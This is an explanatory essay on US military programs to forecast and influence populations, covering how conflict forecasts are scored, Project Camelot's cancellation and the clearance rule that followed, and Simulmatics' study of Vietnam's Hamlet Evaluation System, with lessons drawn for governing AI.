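# Military programs to predict and influence populations, and what they teach about governing AI

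## Population models, influence operations and how to judge a forecast

Since the 1960s, defense agencies, especially in the United States, have paid researchers to build population models, which are statistical or computer models of what a group of people will think or do. The agencies have wanted to know where a revolt will start, who will join it, and what would change those people's minds. The last question matters most for influence operations, organized efforts by a state or group to change what an audience believes or does.

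The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) has renamed its influence operations twice. In 2010 it replaced the term "psychological operations" (PSYOP) with "military information support operations" (MISO), and documents from the next fifteen years mostly use MISO. Secretary Pete Hegseth restored the old term in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025). His memorandum, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), describes planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence "emotions, motives, objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" in ways that favor the department's objectives.

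Demand for population models grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The reasoning appears in *Military Missions and How IOS Models Can Help*, a chapter on individual, organizational and societal (IOS) models in a 2008 National Academies study of behavioral modeling for the military. In a war against terrorist networks, civilian attitudes could matter more than bombs on targets, so models of sensors and weapons were no longer enough. Planners needed to understand why people join terrorist groups, what keeps a neighborhood or region stable, and how American actions change local allegiances. The chapter lists these needs together, as program documents often do, but they require different kinds of knowledge, and a model that meets one need may be useless for another.

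### Three tasks

Forecasting an event means estimating the chance that it will happen in a given place and period, such as the chance of a civil war in a certain country next year. Classification means sorting people or places into types, for example by labeling a village hostile or a traveler a threat. Predicting the effect of an intervention means estimating the difference an action would make, such as how much sending food aid would lower the risk of the war, or how many listeners a radio broadcast would win over.

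A forecast needs only a pattern that persists, so it can be accurate without showing how to change the outcome. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) compared elaborate models of conflict with simple ones that extrapolate from recent violence alone. The simple models matched or beat the elaborate ones across several countries, and data on slow-changing social conditions often added little or made the forecasts worse. The simple models' forecasts are useful as warnings but offer little help in preventing a war, because no policy can change past violence.

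A factor can also be a real cause of conflict and still predict it poorly, for instance because it is one cause among many. Economists have written extensively about how swings in commodity prices help cause civil wars. Yet when Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, fed 60 commodity prices, weighted by each country's exports, into a forecasting model, its forecasts were much worse than those based on conflict history. Mueller and Rauh conclude that prevention requires both a forecast of where trouble is coming and separate evidence that the planned action works.

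In influence operations, too, an accurate prediction of what people think doesn't show how a message would change their views. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of a town's residents favor a ceasefire. That is a good result for target audience analysis, the study of a group to find which messages would influence it, but it doesn't estimate how many more residents would favor a ceasefire after hearing a broadcast. Estimating that requires comparing similar audiences with and without the broadcast, ideally choosing at random which audience hears it.

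A forecasting system becomes an intervention once officials act on its forecasts, even if it carries no message. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper on models that inform decisions about people, treats introducing such a system as a policy change. Evaluators should therefore compare the decisions made with the system to those the bureaucracy would have made without it, and accuracy alone does not settle that comparison.

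Intelligence analysts have made a more practical complaint. In *Following Trends and Triggers*, an article in a CIA journal, Margolis (2012) called quantitative models of state instability "all probability and no impact". Margolis argued that the models could warn of a crisis but did not help leaders think through its shape or scale, or plan a response.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a crisis occurs in 20 of 1,000 country-months, where a country-month is one country observed for one month. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 2%. A model raises 116 alarms, of which 18 precede crises and 98 are false, and it misses the other two crises. Its recall, the share of crises for which it raised an alarm, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of alarms that prove right, is 18 out of 116, or about 16%, so an official who acts on every alarm will be wrong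 about five times in six.

Plain accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is misleading here. The model gets 900 calls right (18 crises and 882 quiet months) and scores 90%, but a rival that always predicts "no crisis" scores 98%.

In *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (2012), a study led from Canada's defense research agency, Tikuisis, Carment and Samy tried to predict crises in 25 countries half a month at a time. Accuracy usually exceeded 90%, but crises occurred in only about 6% of the periods, so a model that never predicted a crisis would have been about 94% accurate. They judged their model's precision and recall too low and too inconsistent for practical use.

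Two other measures suit models that give each case a probability. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of cases without the event that the model wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff for flagging a case. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

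| Measure | Model with 116 alarms | Always "no crisis" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Recall | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 16% | undefined (no alarms) |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.017 | 0.020 |

The AUC in the table counts ties as half. The Brier score assumes that the model's probabilities for months with and without an alarm equal the rates at which crises actually followed. The model has an AUC of 0.90 even though most of its alarms are false, because the AUC compares one crisis month with one quiet month at a time and so ignores the fact that quiet months outnumber crisis months 49 to 1. Both Brier scores look nearly perfect because crises are rare, and only the small gap between them reflects any skill. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) explains that conflict forecasters have historically relied instead on average precision, which averages precision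 over the range of possible recall and so falls when false alarms increase.

Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the model. With the example's recall of 90% and false positive rate of 10%, about 71% of alarms are correct if the event occurs in 21% of cases, 16% if it occurs in 2%, and less than 2% if it occurs in 0.2%. If a program tests its model where trouble is common and then uses it where trouble is rare, a much larger share of its alarms will be false than the test suggested. Classification of individuals has the same weakness. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites a risk tool that American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. In some jurisdictions the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

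The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what people do in response. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh, 2016) estimates that a fairly good model would have to issue about 12 warnings for every true one to catch 90% of civil war outbreaks a year ahead. That rate might be acceptable if each warning led to a discreet diplomatic visit, but not if each led to a military deployment. *Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, gives an example from earthquake prediction in China. Chinese authorities had one celebrated success, at Haicheng, but gave no warning before the 1976 earthquake that killed about a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, more than thirty widely publicized warnings all proved wrong. The evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate predictions.

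### Onset and continuation

Most violence follows recent violence, and this makes it easy to overrate a conflict model. Mueller and Rauh's 2021 study defined an onset as any month with a death in armed conflict after a month without one. By that definition, the risk of renewed fighting is close to 40% right after a conflict stops, and almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous episode. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is around 0.2%.

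The two economists then built a model from three facts about each country: the time since its last conflict death, since its last month with at least 50 deaths, and since its last month with at least 500. Across all onsets, the model reached an AUC of 0.92. When they scored the same predictions only on countries that had been peaceful for ten years, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The high overall score came from ranking countries just out of war above countries long at peace, which an analyst could do without a model. The three facts gave little basis for ranking countries that had all been peaceful for a decade.

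Adding the topics of more than four million newspaper articles raised the AUC for long-peaceful countries to 0.79. But at a base rate of 0.2%, an official would still get many false alarms for each true one.

Predicting that a war will continue is even easier. In their 2016 article, Mueller and Rauh tested a rule that forecasts civil war wherever one is already under way. It did extremely well, and they considered it a crude but fair description of how governments allocate attention. However, the rule can never warn of a war before it starts.

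Tests of current AI systems can have a similar limit. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the language models' main task was to predict escalation in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, defined as deaths over the next 14 days exceeding 130% of the recent two-week level. This happened in 21% of the 310 test cases. A high score would show skill at anticipating surges in wars under way, but not necessarily at predicting which country will fall into war next, an event with a far lower base rate.

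The Arab Spring of 2011 showed why the difference matters. Margolis looked up Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria in four well-known indices of state fragility for the preceding years and found at least 30 countries, and sometimes 100 or more, ranked as worse risks. The countries ranked as most fragile were ones like Somalia and Iraq, whose troubles were already well known. Forecasts designed to look ahead have done better, within limits. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), compared predictions that a team of researchers had made in 2011 with events up to 2018. The predictions were reasonably accurate overall but missed some important regional shifts.

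### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this effect performativity in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their everyday examples from digital platforms, a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and so sends drivers onto it, which makes the forecast wrong. In another, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it.

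In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect ruled out economic forecasting by theory and statistics alone. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave a partial answer in 1954. Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a risk *p*, the resulting risk is *R(p)*. The forecast is correct if *p = R(p)*, and at least one such *p* exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting risk jump.

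Suppose a country faces a 60% risk of revolt without a warning, and publishing a forecast *p* brings in aid that lowers the risk by half of *p*, so that *R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p*. A forecaster who publishes 60% will see revolts in only 30% of such cases and look like an alarmist. Publishing 40% would make the forecast exactly right, but revolts would then occur in 40% of cases, so the most accurate public forecast is not the most useful one.

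Governments may not respond so smoothly. If ministers send peacekeepers only when the forecast reaches 50%, and the peacekeepers cut the risk from 60% to 20%, then no public forecast can be accurate, because a forecast of 50% or more lowers the risk to 20% and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* points out that publishing forecasts can also reveal the threshold at which outsiders are likely to step in, which would help anyone planning a revolt.

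These effects corrupt the record that evaluators rely on. A crisis that a warning helped to avert is recorded as a false alarm, and a developer who retrains the model on that record teaches it to ignore the signs that mattered. Self-fulfilling forecasts make a bad model look accurate. If a model labels a quiet district hostile and the army responds with raids, arrests go up, real hostility probably does too, and the next batch of data supports the label. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, and they liken this condition to an echo chamber. Another model might do much better, but the data at hand will not show it. An article from the United Nations University therefore treats a defense model that escalates perceived threats as an intervention in its own right.

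Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to improve a predictor's score. Learning fits the predictor to people as they are, while steering pushes people toward behavior that is easier to predict. Steering is the whole purpose of an influence operation. If an audience behaves as forecast after a campaign, the planners may have understood it well, changed its behavior, or merely predicted what it would have done anyway.

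### Four questions for every program

Four questions make it possible to compare programs that ran sixty years apart and used very different technology. The first is what the program predicted. The answer should specify which of the three tasks it attempted, for whom and over what period, and whether it dealt with new crises or continuing ones.

The usual minimum for a forecasting model is an out-of-sample test, which *The role of theory in conflict prediction* (Mittermaier, 2026) describes as holding back part of the data, such as the last available year, to stand in for an unknown future. JASON warned that this works only once, since a developer who sees the result and adjusts the model has turned the test data into training data. The group also asked whether developers had used the model on new cases, whether they counted all its predictions or only the successes, and whether the output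 suggested anything useful to do. Some people had urged the Pentagon to relax such standards because the terrorist threat was urgent, advice that JASON called misguided.

In Mueller and Rauh's framework, a policymaker assigns one weight to a missed conflict and another to a false alarm, then picks the cutoff that minimizes the weighted total. The calculation is sound as far as it goes, but the people affected by a false alarm don't choose its weight. They may be raided or put on a watch list, and may never learn that a model was involved.

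The parties that could stop a program include a legislature that controls the money, a defense secretary, the government of the country under study, researchers who refuse to take part, and a company that writes a use restriction (a term forbidding certain uses of its AI model) into a contract. Poor test results can end a program only if one of these parties knows about them and has the power to act.

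## Project Camelot: an Army study of revolution, cancelled in 1965

In 1964 the US Army set out to build a population model that would warn of revolutions in developing countries and show governments how to prevent them. It gave the work to the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), an Army-funded center run by American University in Washington. The study, Project Camelot, would have been the largest social science project in the United States since the Second World War. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cancelled it on July 8, 1965, before the researchers had collected any data. Camelot matters because of how it ended and the rule that followed. It offers no evidence on whether such a model could be accurate, because it never made a forecast.

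### The plan

The sociologist Horowitz (1965), in *Vida y muerte del Proyecto Camelot*, traced the idea for Project Camelot to Army research officers in late 1963. They had watched revolutions in Cuba and Yemen and insurgencies in Vietnam and the Congo, where the Army could not use most of its arsenal, and wondered what social science could offer instead.

On December 4, 1964, SORO sent scholars a short description of the project, which Horowitz reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile* (1967). The researchers would find out whether they could build a "general social systems model" with which to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing nations. They would look for ways to assess a country's potential for "internal war", a term that covered revolutions, insurgencies and coups, and identify actions a government might take to relieve conditions that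 could lead to it. They would also study what kind of information system this work would need. SORO expected to spend about $1.5 million a year for three to four years.

*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reconstructs the research design from SORO's files. In the first year, the staff would build a model from existing theories, relying most on the political scientist Harry Eckstein. He separated the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep social divisions, from its precipitants, the events that set off the violence. The staff would then write 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940 to see which preconditions mattered, and closely study five countries where revolution seemed likely. A final study of a single country would test the finished model's predictions.

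An Army planning document of December 5, 1964, which Horowitz summarized, proposed historical studies in 22 countries. Twelve were in Latin America, and the others included Iran, Thailand and France. By February 1965, SORO's candidates for the five close studies were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Chile, where the scandal broke, was on neither list.

SORO's consultants had collected about 800 hypotheses about internal war, according to *The Best-Laid Schemes* (Deitchman, 1976), a memoir by the official who oversaw the Pentagon's counterinsurgency research. Many of the hypotheses contradicted each other. Some scholars blamed growing poverty, while others blamed rapid economic progress. Some blamed oppressive governments, while others blamed governments that tolerated alienated groups too much. SORO hoped that historical data would show which hypotheses held, and in which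 kinds of society.

All 21 historical cases in the plan were internal wars, so researchers could have learned from them which preconditions came before violence, but not how often the same preconditions occurred without violence following. They therefore could not have estimated how often the model would give false alarms. The final test would have helped little, because one country observed for a year or two would have had at most one or two outbreaks.

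Deitchman also worried about SORO's February 1965 plan, which was to gather data broad enough for many types of model, none of them yet specified, and to start work overseas within months. He wrote to a SORO political scientist that the research itself could change the societies under study, especially if one counted the American ambassador and the local government as part of the system. He advised starting in one country instead of 21. Deitchman and a colleague privately agreed to have the project cancelled if a planning conference in August did not produce a firm design. They controlled the Army's research budget and understood the project's scientific weaknesses better than other officials did, but they did not stop it sooner because they feared that a pause would damage the Pentagon's wider program of social research, which had only just won support.

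### The scandal in Chile

Rex Hopper, a Brooklyn College expert on Latin American revolutions, directed Camelot. On April 5, 1965, he wrote to Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago, inviting him to the August conference and offering him a $2,000 fee. The letter and its enclosure named the Army as sponsor.

Galtung refused, calling the project "an insult against Latin America" in a letter quoted by the American journalist Diuguid (1966) in *A Year After Camelot*. He objected that the plan included studies of counterinsurgency in Latin America but no study of the conditions under which Latin Americans might intervene in the United States. He also feared that Camelot's high pay would wreck the job market for the region's own social scientists. Horowitz listed the Army's sponsorship among Galtung's reasons for refusing, but Galtung denied in the letter that it was the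 reason.

Meanwhile Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was about to visit Chile on other business. SORO offered him a fee, which Horowitz put at $750, to find out informally whether Chilean scholars might cooperate. Nutini presented himself as a representative of the project and discussed large salaries. According to Rohde, he told Chileans that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for the study and that several famous American sociologists had joined it. Both claims were false, and his motive remains unclear.

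The deception failed quickly because Camelot was unclassified and Galtung was showing colleagues the Army's description of it. At a lunch on April 23, the sociologist Edmundo Fuenzalida asked Nutini who was sponsoring the project and what its military implications were. According to Horowitz, Fuenzalida then took out SORO's December 4 notice and read it aloud in Spanish.

Chilean academics discussed the matter for more than a month before they told a government minister, around June 1. Diuguid suspected that professional jealousies had as much to do with the exposure as anger at foreign interference. Raúl Urzúa, who directed the sociology school at the Catholic University, gave the full plan to the Communist Party newspaper *El Siglo*, which ran a story on June 12. American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic in late April, and many Latin Americans were ready to believe the worst.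 Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy, told Chile's Chamber of Deputies that Camelot was espionage disguised as sociology and that it was already under way in Chile and other countries. In fact SORO had not begun fieldwork anywhere, but newspapers on the right and left called the project a Pentagon plot, and the Chamber opened an investigation.

### Who stopped it

Ralph Dungan, the American ambassador in Santiago, sent an angry cable to Washington asking what Camelot was. For two weeks the State Department and the Pentagon blamed each other. Someone leaked the dispute to the *Washington Star*, which put it on the front page on June 27, and Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry. McNamara announced the cancellation on the morning of July 8, hours before a House subcommittee was due to question SORO's director, Theodore Vallance. Vallance learned of it only after arriving to testify.

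The State Department knew more about the project than Dungan's cable suggested. Deitchman counted at least a dozen Army briefings for State officials from August 1964 on, and the department had a representative in the project's planning group. In May 1965 its officials asked the Army to drop a proposed study of French-Canadian separatism, which they thought would offend Canada, and the Army agreed on June 8. But State could only ask, because no rule required the Pentagon to clear research abroad. Allan Evans, a senior intelligence official at State, told colleagues that the uproar in Chile allowed them to act against a "danger we suspected but were unable to prove".

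Rohde concludes that Camelot was cancelled because of this rivalry between departments, not because of doubts about its science. Horowitz, writing months after the cancellation, had reached much the same view, noting that none of the project's public critics questioned whether the model would work. Chileans put pressure on the American government, but only that government could end the project, and it did so for its own reasons. In August, the Senate cut $1.1 million from the defense appropriation because of the cancellation, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds* (1965).

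### The clearance rule

President Lyndon Johnson gave the State Department most of what it wanted. Its officials wrote the *Letter to the Secretary of State on Social Science Research*, dated August 2, 1965, for him to sign. The letter barred government sponsorship of any foreign area research that, in the secretary's judgment, "would adversely affect United States foreign relations". Johnson also asked Secretary Dean Rusk to set up procedures to assure the "propriety" of such research, and to consult the Bureau of the Budget on clearing projects across the government.

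Rusk assigned the job to the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which created the Foreign Affairs Research Council. The council reviewed projects sponsored by the Pentagon and the armed services, the CIA, and the government's information, arms control and foreign aid agencies. A project needed clearance if it involved foreign travel, contact with foreign nationals or other "sensitive" activity. Ambassadors also had to approve research visits to their countries.

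The council exempted grants to academic institutions from its review, even when the Pentagon paid for them. A CIA memorandum filed with the *Letter to Vice Admiral William F. Raborn, Jr. from Dean Rusk* (1965) shows that the agency also intended to keep its clandestine programs outside that review and continue coordinating them directly with State's regional bureaus, if State agreed.

For each project, reviewers weighed the risk to foreign relations against the study's value to the United States. They considered the political climate in the host country, the sensitivity of the subject, the sponsor, and whether the work should be secret. They did not judge whether the research was sound, and few of them had the training to. One State Department official said that clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government". Nobody represented the people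 under study, and the council did not ask whether they had consented.

In its first two years the council reviewed 284 studies and refused six, or about 2%. That figure understates its influence, because in the first year it attached extra conditions to 40% of cases, and agencies may have dropped or changed doubtful projects before submitting them. Ambassadors could be stricter than the council. In July 1965, before the council existed, Lincoln Gordon, the ambassador to Brazil, had an Army study of urban subversion cancelled there, although it continued elsewhere.

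Reviewers usually required greater secrecy or closer coordination with American officials abroad. Their concern was that foreigners would find out about a study and object, and classifying the study reduced that risk without changing the research. The rule gave diplomats a real check on the Pentagon, but it also encouraged secrecy. Any similar clearance system for AI models of foreign populations would have to avoid that weakness.

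### Whose stability?

Camelot's defenders believed that soldiers who understood revolutions would use less force. The sociologist Jessie Bernard, who worked on the project, said its premise was that people could achieve peacefully what they sought through violence. Others on the staff told Horowitz that the Army needed educating. The political scientist Alfred de Grazia asked why the Army could send men to die in foreign conflicts but could not pay for research that might prevent those conflicts. William Goode, a sociologist who had declined a place on the project, still called it the most significant research of the decade and offered to spend ten years on it.

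The critics looked at what the model would treat as success. Horowitz found that the planning documents took a stable society as the desired outcome and described insurgency as a breakdown of social order. The documents did not address whether a revolution might be justified, or what part the United States had played in the countries under study. They proposed to study Paraguay, for example, as a country moving from dictatorship to political stability. Horowitz thought this wording disguised the fact that Paraguay's dictatorship was already stable.

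The project's medical language treated revolt as a disease, which obscured the question of whether the rebels had a case. In the December 4 notice, SORO called "counterinsurgency" a misleading label and suggested that some pronounceable term for "insurgency prophylaxis" would be better. *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) found talk of illness, symptoms, prevention and cure throughout the military and academic writing around Camelot. Vallance told Congress that the name Camelot stood for "a stable society with domestic tranquility and peace and justice for all". The researchers planned to measure the potential for internal war, but the notice contains no comparable plan for measuring justice.

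The documents support the critics' view of the design. SORO proposed to identify actions for governments to take, and an internal statement said the work would help the Army plan "advisory and assistance operations". An unforeseen revolution would count as a failure of such a model, however bad the government it removed. The researchers' peaceful intentions could not change that, because the Army would decide how to use the results. But the defenders had a strong point that cancelling the research would not by itself keep American soldiers at home, since the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic that spring without any such model.

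Few people on either side wanted universities to cut their ties with the Pentagon. Galtung wrote that he saw "nothing wrong in general in Defense Department sponsored research". The new clearance rule angered many American social scientists more than Camelot had. Goode argued that once the State Department approved research in advance, foreigners would take every American scholar for a government agent. Horowitz thought Camelot misconceived but condemned both its cancellation and Johnson's letter as censorship. He feared that the department would gain a veto over work funded by civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation. The council's power was narrower than he feared because academic grants were exempt, but it still covered research done under contract. Much of this argument returned four decades later, when the Army sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan and the Pentagon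 began its Minerva grants to universities.

### What continued

Historians have often treated Camelot as the end of an era. Mark Solovey wrote of an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars stopped believing that social science could be separate from politics. Ron Robin described Camelot as the moment when Cold War faith in a science of behavior collapsed. Rohde disputes this account, at least for the years immediately after the scandal. No American professional association publicly condemned the project. At a joint meeting of scholarly societies in Washington that December, the mood was so friendly that SORO's staff felt no need to defend themselves.

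The Army's records are stronger evidence. On July 9, the day after the cancellation, the Army told SORO that Camelot's objectives remained valid but that one large project was no longer feasible. SORO was to divide the work into separate tasks for universities or foreign research groups. The new assignment was titled *Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency*. Army officials also told the staff to avoid catchy project names and to write any description that outsiders might read in language acceptable to universities, foreign governments and the State Department.

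In August Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, ordered the services to classify future documents that implied American involvement in another country's revolutions or internal defense. The services could publish individual research tasks but not how they related to the overall aim. Brown also suggested gathering data abroad through subcontractors, even at third hand. At his request the National Academy of Sciences formed a new advisory committee, partly to help the Pentagon phrase its projects so that foreign governments and scholars would accept them. Galtung had been able to read Camelot's plans and object to them, but outsiders could see much less of the projects that followed.

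After the scandal, the Army forbade SORO's researchers to speak publicly about their work or contact foreign scientists without permission. Several senior staff resigned, and in 1966 the office changed its name. Deitchman recalled that Congress cut the wider program back to roughly its size before the expansion. Rohde describes the cuts as brief, noting that by fiscal year 1968 the Pentagon had $27 million for foreign area research, compared with $5 million for the State Department. Both accounts can be true if Congress held back the new program for a year or so without ending the older work around it. Rohde also accepts that Camelot exposed a split between academic and military researchers. The split widened in the late 1960s, and much of the work eventually moved to private companies with few ties to universities.

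In Chile the scandal hurt researchers who had nothing to do with the Army. Diuguid reported from Santiago in May 1966 that the government had imposed no formal limits on research, but more people were refusing to answer opinion surveys, especially the well educated. The head of a Chilean journalism school had abandoned a poll because he expected too little cooperation. A survey in August 1965 found that only 16% of respondents had heard of Camelot. They were the most educated respondents, and all of them condemned it. The scandal thus made surveys less reliable for anyone who later wanted to model Chilean opinion.

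In a 1998 essay, the historian Ellen Herman traces one line of later work to Clark Abt, a former Camelot consultant. In 1965 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) hired Abt's company to design Politica, a computer game about internal war that used hundreds of social and psychological variables. One of its inventors, Daniel Del Solar, later said that Politica had predicted that Chile would remain stable after a military takeover and the death of its president, Salvador Allende, and that this result had encouraged the Americans who favored the 1973 coup. This claim rests on one participant's recollection, so it is weak evidence about the coup and does not test the model's accuracy. Herman has firmer evidence about research in Vietnam, where ARPA's Project Agile studied insurgents' motives and villagers' attitudes during the war.

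## Vietnam: Simulmatics and the scoring of hamlets

The Simulmatics Corporation, which had made its name by simulating American voters, worked in Vietnam as an ARPA contractor. In 1967 the Army had it check the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), in which American officers graded almost every hamlet in South Vietnam by how firmly the government controlled it. A later version of the HES helped planners choose where to bomb. Because much of the data survived, economists have been able to estimate the effects of the bombing. The HES therefore provides evidence of how well a population model described people and what happened when officials acted on it.

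### A model of the 1960 election

In *If Then*, the historian Jill Lepore treats Simulmatics, a company that opened in 1959, as a forerunner of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. Its scientists, led by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, used election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. They sorted voters into 480 types and political issues into 52 clusters, according to an extract from Lepore's work on History News Network. This gave them a simulated electorate, a precursor of those that researchers now build from language models.

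Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson explained the method in a 1961 academic article. Each voter type combined traits such as region, size of town, income, race, religion, sex and party. One type might be white, Catholic, Democratic women on low incomes in large eastern cities. For each type and issue cluster, the computer file held the number of people surveyed and the shares for, against and undecided. The researchers then estimated how many people of each type lived in each state. They assumed that people of the same type would vote alike wherever they lived within a region, so they simulated each state as a weighted average of its voter types.

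To simulate a campaign issue, they needed a rule for how each type of voter would react. In August 1960 the issue was the Catholicism of John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate. Catholic Democrats and Protestant Republicans felt no conflict between religion and party, so the model left their usual vote alone. Protestant Democrats did feel a conflict, so the model reduced Kennedy's vote in each of their types by the share who had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic. It also lowered the type's expected turnout. If 70% of a type normally voted Democratic and 20% rejected a Catholic candidate, Kennedy would get 50% before the turnout adjustment.

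Pool and Abelson reported a correlation of 0.82 between Kennedy's simulated and actual results across the states they simulated, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their political data all dated from 1958 or earlier, so this was a real forecast, and a good one. But a correlation measures only whether the states fall in the right order and at the right relative distances. Adding ten points to Kennedy's simulated result in every state would not have changed it. Much of the fit may also have come from knowing where Democrats and Catholics lived, so it is weak evidence that the rule for their reactions was right.

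The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* recounts that the company also claimed to have helped Kennedy win, partly by persuading him not to play down his religion. A good fit to the state results cannot support this claim about the effect of the company's advice, because Kennedy might have made the same choice without the model.

### From voters to villagers

According to Khurana's *Jill Lepore on forgotten data firm Simulmatics Corporation*, Simulmatics began psychological research in Vietnam in 1965 and ran an office in Saigon. Its election method depended on years of polls and official returns, but rural South Vietnam had nothing comparable. A regular monthly opinion survey did not begin there until March 1970. Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook*, a review of Lepore's book, lists counterinsurgency among the company's attempts rather than its achievements.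 Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970.

Simulmatics' study of the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) is a good example of what the company could do without a simulation. The system had started in January 1967 at the request of Secretary McNamara, who wanted to follow the war through numbers. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A, the most secure, to E, on military, political, economic and social conditions. A separate category covered hamlets that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled outright. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where clerks entered them into a computer.

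For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), teams of American officers and civilian analysts questioned advisers in 40 districts. Saigon University students separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts used these interviews to assign their own grades, then compared them with the advisers' grades to test whether different observers give the same grade (reliability). They did not claim to test whether the grades were true (validity), because they had no independent measure of the truth.

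| Compared with the advisers' grades | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' own judgment | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | – | – |

The correlations in the table show moderate agreement on security and much less on development, which included schools, health care and public works. There was almost no agreement with ordinary villagers. The advisers' overall grade came within one letter of the villagers' in 68.9% of hamlets, but chance would have produced 66.8%, because most grades were near the middle of the scale.

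Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the HES "basically sound" for tracking national and district trends. One reason was that every set of grades contained random error, which lowers the correlation between any two sets. Another was that villagers could speak to only 16 of the system's 35 topics. But they warned that grades on specific topics were too unreliable for judging a single hamlet.

The study's evidence for the security grades was weaker than it looked. Nearly half the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source for their grades, so when advisers and chiefs agreed, the advisers were partly agreeing with their own informants. The analysts' judgment rested on interviews with the same chiefs and villagers. The students interviewed nobody in hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong, because it was too dangerous, so the study could not show how reliable the grades were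 where the insurgents were strongest.

### Pressure on the people who reported

An adviser whose hamlets improved might expect a better performance review, so the Army wanted to know whether advisers were inflating their grades. Provincial officers all denied using the grades to assess advisers. Only one of the 40 advisers said his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two said the South Vietnamese district chief had pressed them to change a grade, but neither changed it.

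Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating the grades, but asking officers, even anonymously, whether they had shaded their reports could not establish that. In the monthly records, upward changes far outnumbered downward ones. Conditions may really have improved in 1967, but the researchers conceded that some deterioration might have gone unreported. In a later memoir, David Donovan, who watched advisers compile HES reports, accused them of working hastily and raising their answers over time to feign progress.

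The problem could be worse with another wartime statistic, the count of enemy dead. Parts of the American military treated the count as a main measure of success. Critics said that this encouraged soldiers to break the rules on whom they could attack, and in 1970 an internal report by the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge. The count also included civilians. The incentive to report more enemy dead distorted the data and, if the critics were right, also led to deaths.

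Honest advisers could also send in poor data. Of the 40 in the study, 22 had no working knowledge of Vietnamese. In 70% of districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own observation were Vietnamese. An adviser with more than 80 hamlets to grade each month could hardly know them all. Advisers also tended to visit fewer of their hamlets when they thought the district was dangerous. Seven of the 11 who considered their district's security low visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who considered it high. The grades for insecure hamlets, where a mistake was likely to matter most, therefore tended to rest on the least direct observation.

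Advisers were noticeably more optimistic than other observers about development, though not about security. The study attributed this partly to training. In districts that also had a civilian adviser, the military adviser was more likely to know about local politics and economic conditions. A soldier can misjudge a school system even when he isn't trying to please his superiors, so protecting him from pressure would not correct the error.

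### A score built with Bayes's rule

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective score. In the revised HES, which started as a pilot in 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade from their answers. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation from computer tapes and uncataloged military papers.

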